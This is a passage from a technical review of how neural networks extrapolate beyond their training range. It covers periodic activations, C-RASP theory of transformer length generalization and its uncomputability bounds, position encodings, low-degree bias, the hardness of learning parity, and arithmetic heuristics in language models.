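where a sets the frequency. The straight term helps training, and two units can cancel it, since Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = 2 sin²(ax)/a is purely periodic. The cancellation has to be accurate. If the two output weights differ by 0.01, the sum drifts by 0.01x.

Their "universal extrapolation theorem" states that a wide enough Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous periodic function with piecewise continuous slope arbitrarily well, on the whole real line at once. Like the universal approximation theorems, though, it does not establish whether training finds the right weights.

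In practice, training found good weights for simple cases. Unlike ReLU and tanh networks, a Snake network recovered the frequency of sin x and continued the wave well beyond the data, though with a slightly wrong amplitude. For sin x + sin(4x)/4, the result depended on Snake's frequency parameter, a. With a = 1, the network treated the faster wave as noise, and with a = 16, it appeared to learn both. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values from 5 to 50 when the target is expected to be periodic, so the user still has to guess the frequency unless a is learned as well.

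The evidence from real data is weaker. From 25 readings of one person's body temperature, a Snake network produced a daily cycle with its low point around 4 a.m., a time of day with no readings. ReLU and tanh networks drifted above 39 °C within twenty days of the last reading. There was no test set, so this shows only that Snake's prediction was plausible. Among models fitted to a US stock-market index up to January 2020, Snake had the lowest error for the next four months. However, periodic units produce cycles whether or not the target has them, and Snake's longer forecast was a recession until early 2022, whereas US share prices reached record highs in 2021.

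Even a small mistake in the frequency of periodic input features can greatly increase the error outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues' network extrapolated the sine once it received sin x and cos x as inputs. In a related task with several inputs, they set the frequency of these features 10% too low, and the root-mean-square error outside the training range rose from 0.008 to 0.258. Without periodic features, it was 0.554. Inside the range, the error was slightly lower with the wrong frequency than with the right one, so anyone choosing between them by that error would have picked the wrong one.

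### Comparison with symbolic models

Because physical laws extrapolate well, several groups have compared networks with models that consist of explicit formulas. Aguilar and colleagues trained both kinds of model on data from narrow ranges, using the data raw and after a transformation suited to the target. For Kepler's third law, they trained on 1,881 real exoplanets close to their stars and tested on 481 more distant ones. The table gives relative errors outside the training range.

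| Target | Network, raw data | Network, transformed data | Linear regression, transformed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| x², trained on [1, 2] | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| Chemical reaction rates | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Kepler's third law | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

The network matches linear regression only for the sine. Encoding x as (sin x, cos x) maps every new input to a point on the circle that the training data already cover, so the network only has to interpolate. Taking logarithms or products of the inputs makes the other targets linear, but the new inputs still fall outside the training range. The trained networks did not continue the line beyond that range, which linear regression does by construction.

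SINDy builds a formula by selecting a few terms from a library, so its success depends on whether the library contains the right terms. With logarithms, its error on Kepler's law was 2.1%. When it fitted the sine function with a library of polynomial terms, it matched the training range almost perfectly, but its error outside that range was above 9,999%.

Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute the advantage of physical laws to the variety of behaviour their equations can produce. They tried to give a network more variety by summing sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. The mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for the sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for tanh. By their own theorem, each subnetwork still tends to a constant, and so does the sum, so the gain on the sine can only hold for a limited distance.

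Pretraining can also supply the assumption of periodicity. In experiments by Aguilar and colleagues, TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%, although it had no periodic features. They then gave it values of the degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which nearly coincides with the sine on the training range. It again forecast an oscillation, which differed from the sine by 9.5% and from the polynomial that had produced the data by 99.8%.

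## When transformers stay correct on longer inputs

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives a number as a sequence of digits, so adding numbers longer than those in training tests length generalization. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit addition, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers did let models generalize to 60 digits, and beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

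Theorists mostly study simpler functions of a string of bits, such as parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and majority (whether the ones outnumber the zeros). For strings of a given length, both depend only on the number of ones. Yet transformers can learn majority and stay accurate on longer strings, while they fail on parity. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), small transformers did not even fit the training data for parity.

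The way attention works explains part of the difference between majority and parity. At each position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. If all scores are equal, the head can return the share of ones so far. Majority only requires comparing this share with one half, but parity requires the output to flip with each additional one, even though that changes the share by just 1/n in a string of n bits.

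### C-RASP, a language for counting

C-RASP is a small programming language for functions of this kind. Each line of a program is true or false at each position of the string. A line can test the current symbol, combine earlier lines with "and", "or" and "not", or compare counts. The count #[φ] is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where φ is true. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. The single line #[1] − #[0] > 0 computes majority.

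Yang and colleagues give a program for balanced brackets that are never nested more than four deep. It can be written in three lines:

- inside: #[(] − #[)] ≥ 0 and #[(] − #[)] ≤ 4
- always: #[not inside] = 0
- accept: always and #[(] = #[)]

The first line checks that the number of open brackets is between zero and four at the current position. The second checks that this has been true at every position so far. The string "())(" shows why it is needed:

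| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| #[(] − #[)] | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| inside | true | true | false | true |
| #[not inside] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | false | true | false | false |

The string has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the count of bad positions stays at 1 after the third symbol. The same three lines work for strings of any length. The program has depth two because it counts the positions where a line is false, and that line also contains counts.

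Every C-RASP program can be converted into a transformer. Each count becomes an attention head with equal scores, which returns the share of positions where the line is true. Comparing these shares gives the same result as comparing the counts. No C-RASP program computes parity on strings of every length.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that transformers generalize to longer inputs on a task if a short program in the language RASP-L solves it at every length. The conjecture fitted experiments but was not precise enough to prove. In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a formal version that replaces RASP-L with a related language, C-RASP. Their proof assumes an idealized learner that fits all the data up to some length and chooses among transformers by a fixed rule. As the training length grows, its choices converge to a single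 algorithm. If a C-RASP program computes the target function, the learner is correct on longer inputs once the training length is large enough.

Theorists call this learning in the limit, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The learner eventually stops making mistakes, but the theorem can't be used to tell when this has happened. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers transformers with no position encodings or with absolute ones, which assign a fixed vector to each position. Many current language models use other encodings.

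In experiments on formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), C-RASP has been a good predictor of whether transformers stay correct on longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports experiments in which transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for the languages that C-RASP can express and fell steadily for the others.

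But C-RASP leaves out attention's ability to weight positions by what is stored there, because its counts weight all positions equally. This ability helps transformers with the k-hop induction task, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol, reads the symbol that followed it, and repeats this k times. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP needs exponentially large programs for a retrieval task that ordinary transformers solve efficiently. They also trained small transformers that generalized to longer inputs on k-hop induction, although C-RASP predicts that it is hard. Across the seven theories they compared, predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. Even a correct prediction of failure may have the wrong explanation. On parity, the transformers failed to fit the training data, which points to a problem with optimization, not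 with what a transformer can express.

### Length complexity

How long do the training strings have to be? Take all the programs with at most c symbols. Any two that compute different functions disagree on some string, and one of these strings is the shortest. The length complexity f(c) is the largest such shortest length over all pairs:

f(c) = max over pairs P, P′ that differ of min{|w| : P and P′ disagree on w}.

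For example, #[1] ≥ 8 and #[1] ≥ 9 agree on every string of up to seven bits and first disagree on the string of eight ones.

Suppose a program of size at most c computes the target. A learner given c and the correct output for every string up to length f(c) can identify the target exactly by going through the programs of size at most c and keeping one that fits. To determine when to stop collecting data, the learner also needs an algorithm that takes c and computes a number that is at least f(c).

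Such an algorithm would also decide whether two programs compute the same function, since running both on every string up to the computed length would be enough. Conversely, anyone who can decide whether two programs are equivalent can compute this length by listing the pairs of programs up to size c, discarding the equivalent ones, finding the shortest string on which each remaining pair disagrees, and taking the maximum length of these strings. Thomas Chen and colleagues established this connection in 2025. They also found computable bounds for programs of depth one and for some programs of depth two, but left the general case open.

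### Why no algorithm can compute a bound

Yang and colleagues settled the general case by proving that no computable bound exists, even for programs of depth two. Their proof turns Diophantine equations into programs. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whose solutions must also be whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

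Every Diophantine equation can be broken down into equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z. A string represents the value of each variable x by the number of times the letter x occurs, written #[x]. For x + y = z, a program only has to check that #[x] + #[y] = #[z].

Multiplication needs a pattern. Let Y and Z be two additional letters that serve as markers, and consider the strings

xⁿ (zⁿ y Zⁿ Y)ᵐ,

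in which the superscripts give the number of repetitions. With n = 3 and m = 2 this is xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's, so it represents 3 × 2 = 6. A C-RASP program can recognise the pattern by counting. It checks that y and Y alternate and that the other letters occur only in their proper places. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y the two numbers must be equal. This forces all the blocks to have the same size.

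The complete program checks that the input has one such segment for each simple equation, with separators between them, and that each variable has the same count in every segment where it appears. It accepts at least one string exactly when the original equation has a solution, so it computes the same function as a program that rejects everything exactly when the equation has no solution. A computable bound on the length of the shortest input on which the two programs disagree would therefore let us decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

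The length complexity is finite for each c, but no computable function of c stays above it for all c. The result also applies to transformers with two or more layers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because they compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

### Fixed precision and its exponential bound

A computable bound does exist if the transformer also rounds inside attention. Very small attention weights become zero, so a head can't average over arbitrarily many positions and can only count up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues show that these transformers correspond to a fragment of C-RASP in which counts have no negative coefficients, so a program can't subtract one count from another.

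In this fragment, "at least c ones so far" can be rewritten as a chain saying that there is a one, another one before it, and so on, c times. The rewritten program may be exponentially larger than the original, because the chain has c steps while the number c takes only about log₂ c binary digits to write. But if a program in this rewritten form accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the rewritten program's size. The length complexity is therefore at most exponential in the size of the original program.

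The bound cannot be improved in general. Over an alphabet with the single letter a, the program #[a] = 1,000,000 has a constant of only 20 binary digits, but the shortest string that distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything has a million letters.

Transformers with this computable bound can express considerably less. Majority lies outside the fragment because it compares two counts that can both grow without limit. The bracket language is also outside it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) describes fixed-precision transformers without position encodings as automata that can never return to a state they have left, but reading brackets requires going back and forth between the same depths.

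### What the worst case means for ordinary training

The learner in these theorems receives every string up to a given length and fits them all perfectly. An ordinary training run sees only a sample of those strings, so it cannot support a stronger guarantee. Therefore, no general method can use a limit on program size to compute a training length that guarantees a transformer with precise attention will be correct at every length.

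A particular task may not require enormously long training strings. The theorem concerns the length needed to exclude every wrong program, including one that differs from the target only on strings that encode the solution of some equation. Many tasks need far less than this worst case. For majority and programs of depth one, the bound of Chen and colleagues grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program. A learner can also end up with the right program before the data exclude all the others, because its training procedure favours that program.

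Yang and colleagues offer their result as one reason why length generalization in experiments is always partial. They mention transformers that generalize from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but get worse on long enough strings. However, their explanation is weak for simple tasks. On majority, quite short strings already rule out every other small program of depth one. A more likely cause is that training found weights that are only approximately right.

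A small error in a threshold can make a model fail only on longer inputs. Suppose a model has to decide whether most of the bits in a string are ones. It computes the share of ones exactly but answers "yes" only when the share exceeds 0.501 instead of 0.5. It makes no mistakes on strings of odd length up to 499, because even the narrowest majority there is larger than 0.501. If the training strings were all in this range, tests at the training lengths would not reveal the error. The model first fails at length 501, on strings with 251 ones. It is wrong on about 2.5% of random strings of length 1,001, 8% at length 10,001, and 48% at length 1,000,001.

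### Bounds for approximate agreement

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) require only approximate agreement, not exact identification. They study how large N must be so that any two transformers that agree to within ε on all strings up to length N also agree approximately on all longer strings. For any long string x, their proofs construct a short string z such that each transformer gives nearly the same output on z as on x. If the transformers agree on z, they must therefore nearly agree on x.

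For one layer this works because the output depends mainly on the proportions of the symbols that receive attention, and a short string can reproduce those proportions closely. The required length is at most of order

max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε² }.

Here p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. The bound depends on the size of the weights through L. The position encodings repeat with period Δ, the special treatment of nearby positions extends over τ symbols, and |Σ| is the size of the alphabet. When the second term dominates, halving the permitted error quadruples the required length, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128. For two layers, the bound grows exponentially with the size of the weights in the first layer.

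Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compute the sine of a multiple of (c₀ − c₁)/(c₀ + c₁), where c₀ and c₁ are the counts of two symbols in the input string. As the test strings grew, the error levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer and at a higher value when the sine oscillated faster. The same pattern appeared in a task with periodic positions and, for two-layer transformers, in a task that required finding earlier occurrences of a short sequence.

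These bounds are consistent with the uncomputability result because they cover only networks with one or two layers and require the network's internal functions to change gradually, while C-RASP programs rely on sharp comparisons. The difference matters for yes-or-no targets such as majority. A model that estimates the share of ones almost perfectly at every length, but uses a threshold of 0.501 instead of 0.5, still gives the wrong answer on nearly half of all very long strings.

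### Fewer but longer training strings

The amount of training data depends on the number of strings as well as their length. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, use the number of strings to address an awkward case for C-RASP. For every fixed k, a C-RASP program can recognise the strings that have an even number of ones and at most k ones in total, because it can list the permitted counts. Yet in experiments, transformers do not generalize to longer strings even at k = 50.

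Zetzsche and colleagues prove that a number of training strings exponential in k is enough for the capped version of parity, and that a number polynomial in k is enough for checking only whether there are more than k ones. In their experiments, transformers generalized much better on the second task. The comparison is suggestive, but the exponential number is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that capped parity needs that many strings.

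Henry and colleagues study how to divide a fixed training budget between the number of strings and their length. For fixed-precision transformers, they combine the learned model and the target into one automaton that reads a string and records whether the two have disagreed. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most C times. Training strings therefore have to be long enough to take it to the end of its longest chain of states, after which further symbols change nothing.

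If the symbols are random and the alphabet has s letters, each symbol has a chance of at least 1/s of moving the automaton on. With N training strings of length up to K, the error on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by N·a(K), where

a(K) = the probability of at least C successes in K trials with success probability 1/s.

With two letters and C = 10, a(K) is 1/1024 for K = 10 and 0.588 for K = 20. Doubling the length therefore gives the same guarantee with about 600 times fewer strings, or 300 times fewer symbols. Doubling it again, to 40, raises a(K) only to 0.9997. The number of strings falls by a factor of 1.7, but each string is twice as long, so the total number of symbols rises.

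In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a string contained every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. Only about three in a million random strings of length 15 do, compared with 60% of strings of length 50. Henry and colleagues varied the number and length of the training strings and tested on strings five times as long. In this and two other tasks, longer training strings greatly reduced the number needed. More complex targets required more and longer strings, but the size of the trained network had little effect.

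The guarantee covers average error on random strings, so it allows mistakes on rare ones. Its constants are also too large to yield a realistic training length for a given model. But the experiments support the advice to make training strings long enough before collecting more of them.

### How many parameter settings are exactly right

A program or a suitable set of weights may exist and still be hard for training to find. Zhu and Chiang (2026) estimate this difficulty in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* by drawing every parameter of a one-layer transformer at random from a fixed interval. The solution volume at length n is the probability that the resulting transformer is correct on every input of that length. They calculate how fast this volume shrinks as n grows for majority, parity, FIRST (which returns the first bit of the string) and INDEX (which returns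 the bit at a position k given at the end of the input).

For FIRST, attention must concentrate on the first position, and a range of parameters achieves this at every large length. For majority, the decision threshold must lie between (n − 1)/2 and (n + 1)/2 1s, a gap that shrinks relative to n. For parity, the output must flip with every additional 1, but a network with h hidden ReLU units has only h breakpoints. With the eight units used in the experiments, no parameter setting computes parity on strings of ten or more bits.

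INDEX is more subtle. The attention score must have its peak at position k for every possible k. The difference between the score at position k + Δ and the score at k is

Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ),

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the weights. If χ, ℓ and φ are zero and δ is negative, the difference is negative for every Δ other than zero, and the peak is in the right place. But any error in χ is multiplied by k², and any error in ℓ by k. For positions up to n, χ must be accurate to about 1/n² and ℓ to about 1/n. The volume therefore shrinks like 1/n³, or a thousandfold when the length grows tenfold.

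Zhu and Chiang trained on strings of up to 51 bits and tested on strings of 511 bits, with 20 random starts for each task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | Solution volume at length n | Mean accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | roughly constant | 100% |
| MAJORITY | proportional to 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| INDEX | proportional to 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| INDEX, modified model | proportional to 1/n | 85.1% |
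| PARITY | 0 | not trained |

Zhu and Chiang used the formula to modify the model, limiting the size of the term that multiplies the squared position so that its error no longer grows with k². The change added no parameters and raised accuracy on INDEX from about 60% to 85%. Across 100 transformers of the original design, those with smaller errors in χ and ℓ tended to be more accurate on longer strings. These results are better evidence than the ranking of four tasks, because they link the failure to particular weights and show that changing the weights' effect improves accuracy.

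Volume does not always predict accuracy on longer inputs. When Zhu and Chiang added sinusoidal position encodings to the majority model, the volume shrank faster, like 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy at length 511 rose slightly, to 87.5%. Gradient descent does not draw weights uniformly at random, and the analysis covers only a single layer with one attention head. At 85% accuracy, the modified model also still returns the wrong bit in about one case in seven.

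### Position encodings

Many fixes change how the model represents positions. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) explains that with absolute encodings, the vectors for positions beyond the longest training string are never trained. Attention scores at those positions therefore contain no learned information about where a symbol is. Rescaling the trained vectors to cover a longer range did not restore accuracy. Training with position numbers chosen at random from a larger range can help, because the later vectors are then trained too.

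Addition also requires the model to match digits with the same place value. To help with this, Abacus embeddings, which Sean McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, encode each digit's position within its number. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists their result: a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with 97.9% accuracy. This is a large improvement on the failure between 15 and 20 digits.

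Another model from 2024 reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 40 digits. Its inputs included index hints, which are extra symbols that mark matching digits, and it used a position encoding called FIRE, which learns how attention should depend on distance. When rotary encodings, which rotate vectors by an angle that depends on position, replaced FIRE, accuracy fell to 0% even with the same hints. Yang and colleagues also note that such results are sensitive to the random initial weights and the learning rate. Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks need different encodings.

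### Written-out steps and looped models

A model can also write down intermediate results. For the parity of 1011, it can write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new parity then depends only on the previous one and the next input bit, so the model never has to extract parity from an average over the whole string. With enough written-out steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) shows theoretically that training can lead one-layer models to a step-by-step procedure that extends to longer problems.

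Small errors add up even when a model writes out its steps. If each step of a parity calculation has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the final answer is right 91% of the time after 100 steps and 57% after 1,000. The model must also find the correct next input bit at positions it never saw in training, so it still needs suitable position encodings.

Looped transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation on longer inputs without new weights. The parity model in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) runs n loops on an input of n bits. But *Position as Probability* reports that a looped model for addition had perfect accuracy at the predetermined number of loops and zero accuracy with fewer or more.

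Looped transformers can fail on deeper inputs even when they are given the correct depth. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes models that learned to evaluate expressions with one or two levels of brackets and received the correct depth at test time. With learned position encodings, accuracy just beyond the training depths dropped from 100% to 55% on Boolean expressions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 100% to 10% on arithmetic expressions, where guessing gives 10%. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found a procedure that worked better on longer inputs, in looped models that follow chains of facts through a knowledge graph. After training on inputs up to length 12, one model's attention still moved along the chain in the same way on longer inputs, with no loss at length 15 on the study's measure of recovery.

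## Learned shortcuts that match the rule on typical inputs

Models can also be wrong on inputs of ordinary length and range, such as sums in which a carry passes through many columns. Suppose a program adds twenty-digit numbers but decides whether a carry reaches a column by checking only the ten columns to its right. It makes a mistake only when each of those ten columns sums to nine and a carry enters them from further right, which happens in about one in two billion random sums. When the program adds 1 to a row of twenty nines, it returns nine nines followed by eleven zeros instead of the correct 1 followed by twenty zeros.

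A procedure like this is a shortcut because it takes less work than the rule and gives the same output on nearly all typical inputs. Random training data contain almost no examples where the shortcut and addition give different outputs. Which one a network learns therefore depends on which is easier to find by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce the error.

### A preference for low degree

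Abbe and colleagues studied which function gradient descent tends to choose when the training data omit some inputs. They write each function of ±1 bits as a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, the majority of three votes is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3 because its largest product contains three bits. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the data with the least weight on the largest products, then the least on the next largest, and so on.

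If the training data for the parity of two bits, x₁x₂, leaves out the input where both are −1, the function x₁ + x₂ − 1 is correct on the three remaining inputs and has degree 1 instead of 2. At (−1, −1) it returns −3, but the correct answer is 1. In the earlier voting example, where the first two voters never both vote −1 in training, the minimum-degree fit is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. For the votes (−1, −1, +1) it returns +1, although the majority voted −1.

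Abbe and colleagues trained small transformers on the two-bit parity and two other targets, each with 15 input bits and some combinations missing from the training data. The transformers learned functions very close to the minimum-degree ones.

When the last bit never varies in training, two parities fit the data, and the same preference determines which one is learned. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator uses only bits that varied in training. If it used a bit that was always 1, replacing that bit with the constant 1 would preserve the fit and reduce the weight on large products. A learner with this preference therefore leaves out the last bit, whether or not the target includes it.

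The preference is easiest to explain for a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. If these weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With d inputs, a random hidden unit's squared correlation with a product of k bits is on average of order 1/dᵏ, so building that product takes a sum of squared weights of order dᵏ. Each extra bit in the product multiplies this sum by about d. The theorem assumes very many hidden units and inputs, a target that depends on only a few bits, and a suitable activation function. The preference is weaker with ReLU units.

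The preference for lower-degree terms has exceptions. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers kept part of the higher-degree term. A transformer nearly recovered a four-bit parity with one bit frozen when those four bits were its entire input, but adding a few irrelevant inputs brought the preference back. Abbe and colleagues give the same explanation for the transformer, mentioned earlier, that used five bits that had never varied. The bits' positions can also matter. Some transformers had no position encodings and let each position attend only to earlier ones. When the target was x₀x₁ and x₀ was frozen at +1, these transformers learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ on average. For x₀ = −1 this equals −0.1x₁, which has the correct sign but a tenth of the correct size. For most other placements of the bits, the frozen bit had almost no influence.

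### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

When the training data cover all inputs, no low-degree function can substitute for a large parity. But gradient descent has trouble learning the parity, because the gradients contain almost no information about which bits matter.

The standard explanation uses the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the training distribution, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent works roughly this way, since each update is an average over many examples, with some error from sampling noise and rounding.

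Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset S of n uniformly random bits. Since y is either +1 or −1, every query has the form

q(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x),

and the average of g is the same for every S. The subset affects the reply only through the correlation between h and the parity of S. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of these correlations, added up over all 2ⁿ subsets, come to at most 1. At most 1/τ² subsets can therefore have a correlation larger than τ. For all the others, the average of g is an acceptable reply, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets.

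With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a query rules out at most a million of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, so the learner may need about 10²⁴ queries. A network with a billion weights gets a billion such averages per update, but could still need about 10¹⁵ updates.

Parity is easy for algorithms that use each example exactly. Every example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to S. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine S with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations almost instantly. But even a few wrong labels can make this method fail. The statistical-query argument is also weak for small subsets, because there are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100.

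Changing the distribution of the inputs can make parity learnable. If each bit is −1 only 5% of the time, its mean is μ = 0.9. The covariance between a single bit and the parity of k bits is then μᵏ⁻¹(1 − μ²) if the bit is one of those k, and zero otherwise. For k = 10 this is 0.074, large enough to detect with a few thousand examples. With uniform bits, μ and all of these covariances are zero. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves under a standard cryptographic assumption that some other Boolean functions can be learned efficiently only from a distribution that differs from the test distribution.

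Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a curriculum that started with strings containing very few −1s and gradually allowed more. The network learned the parity of 30 bits, whereas the same network without the curriculum failed even with 100,000 examples. Strings with few −1s are rare in random data, so the method should work better if the trainer can request them.

### Automata in fewer layers than steps

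Labels for intermediate results also help. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a state by a fixed rule. For parity, the state is the parity of the bits read so far. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than the string has symbols, so it cannot use a separate layer for each update.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can compute every state of an automaton exactly. It can combine the state updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until it has covered the whole input, which takes only seven rounds for 100 symbols. Parity takes even fewer steps, because attention can count the ones and the next part of the network can determine whether the count is odd.

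The team then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state after every symbol. Each model was trained on at most a million strings. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new random strings. For parity, the labels included the parity of the first bit, the first two bits and so on. This built-in curriculum may be one reason training succeeded here, whereas the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues could not even fit their training data for parity.

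In training, half the bits were ones on average. When Liu and colleagues tested the model with other shares of ones, its accuracy on parity fell, and the errors occurred on strings with unusual numbers of ones. They suggest that the model counts the ones correctly but has not learned whether the rare counts are odd or even. A million random strings of 100 bits have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including one with 80 or more ones. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a stored state after each symbol, made no errors at any share they tested.

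### Remembering a single bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested models on an even simpler automaton. The input is a list of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must return the bit stored last. A transformer only needs to find the most recent "write" and copy its bit.

The training strings had 256 instructions each, of which 80% on average were "ignore". Apart from a few runs in which training had not converged, the transformers made no mistakes on 26,508 reads from the same distribution, but they did make mistakes on sparse strings (98% "ignore") and dense strings (10%). The error rate varied greatly between training runs and even within a single run. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth as many strings, made no mistakes in any of 100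 runs.

Every string in the sparse test could also occur in training, but long gaps between writes were very rare there. A stretch of 100 instructions without a "write" has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, under the training distribution and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, under the sparse one. Errors may occur because attention spreads too thinly. If the correct position scores 5 points higher than all the others, it receives 94% of the attention among 10 positions but only 23% among 512. Thinly spread attention doesn't explain the errors on dense strings, where the last "write" is usually close by. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect several mechanisms, including attention that concentrates on the wrong "write".

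They trained 10,625 transformers to find a remedy. Penalties that made attention concentrate on fewer positions cut errors by a factor of ten. More training data of the same kind, longer training and larger networks also helped, but far less than adding rare strings to the training data. After training on a mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% "ignore" instructions, a transformer with 19 million parameters made no detected errors in 6 of 25 runs and few in the rest.

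### Heuristics in language models

Early chatbots made scattered mistakes on long sums. In examples that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-3.5 added 84,935,834 and 23,572,898 and got 108,008,732, which has one wrong digit. GPT-4 got this sum right but failed on 16-digit numbers. The team picked these examples to show failures, so the examples don't show how often the models made mistakes.

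In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, answer short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem and measured how much this shifted the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on a given operation.

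Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. No such neuron determines the answer alone, but several together can. If one promotes results from 150 to 180 and another promotes results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are promoted by both.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less. On problems the model got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, but the errors did not come from a shortage of relevant neurons.

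This is good evidence that the models did not use column-by-column addition or subtraction on these problems. But people defined the patterns, and a neuron counted as a match if it overlapped enough with one. The models also read each number up to some limit as a single symbol, so they had no separate digits to work with. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read digit by digit might work differently. Enough heuristics together can also be exactly right on a limited range of numbers, although Llama3-8B's were not.

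### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication combines many digits at once. Number the digits of the factors a and b and of the product c from the right, starting at 0. Then

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10,

where s_k is the sum of all products a_i·b_j with i + j = k, and r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous column. For two four-digit factors, c₃ depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry.

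In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication problems, and it got fewer than 1% of the products right. It quickly learned the digits at the ends of the product (c₀, c₁ and c₇) and later c₂, but never the four digits in between. A 12-layer model did no better.

The same small model reached 100% with a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first spelled out the partial products and running sums, then omitted more of these symbols after each pass through the data until only the factors and the product remained. In the successful model, the first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the sequence, and the second layer retrieved them when needed. Bai and colleagues could also read the value s_k + r_{k−1} much more accurately from the successful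 model's internal activity than from the failed model's. When they also trained the model to predict this value, it learned multiplication without any written-out steps.

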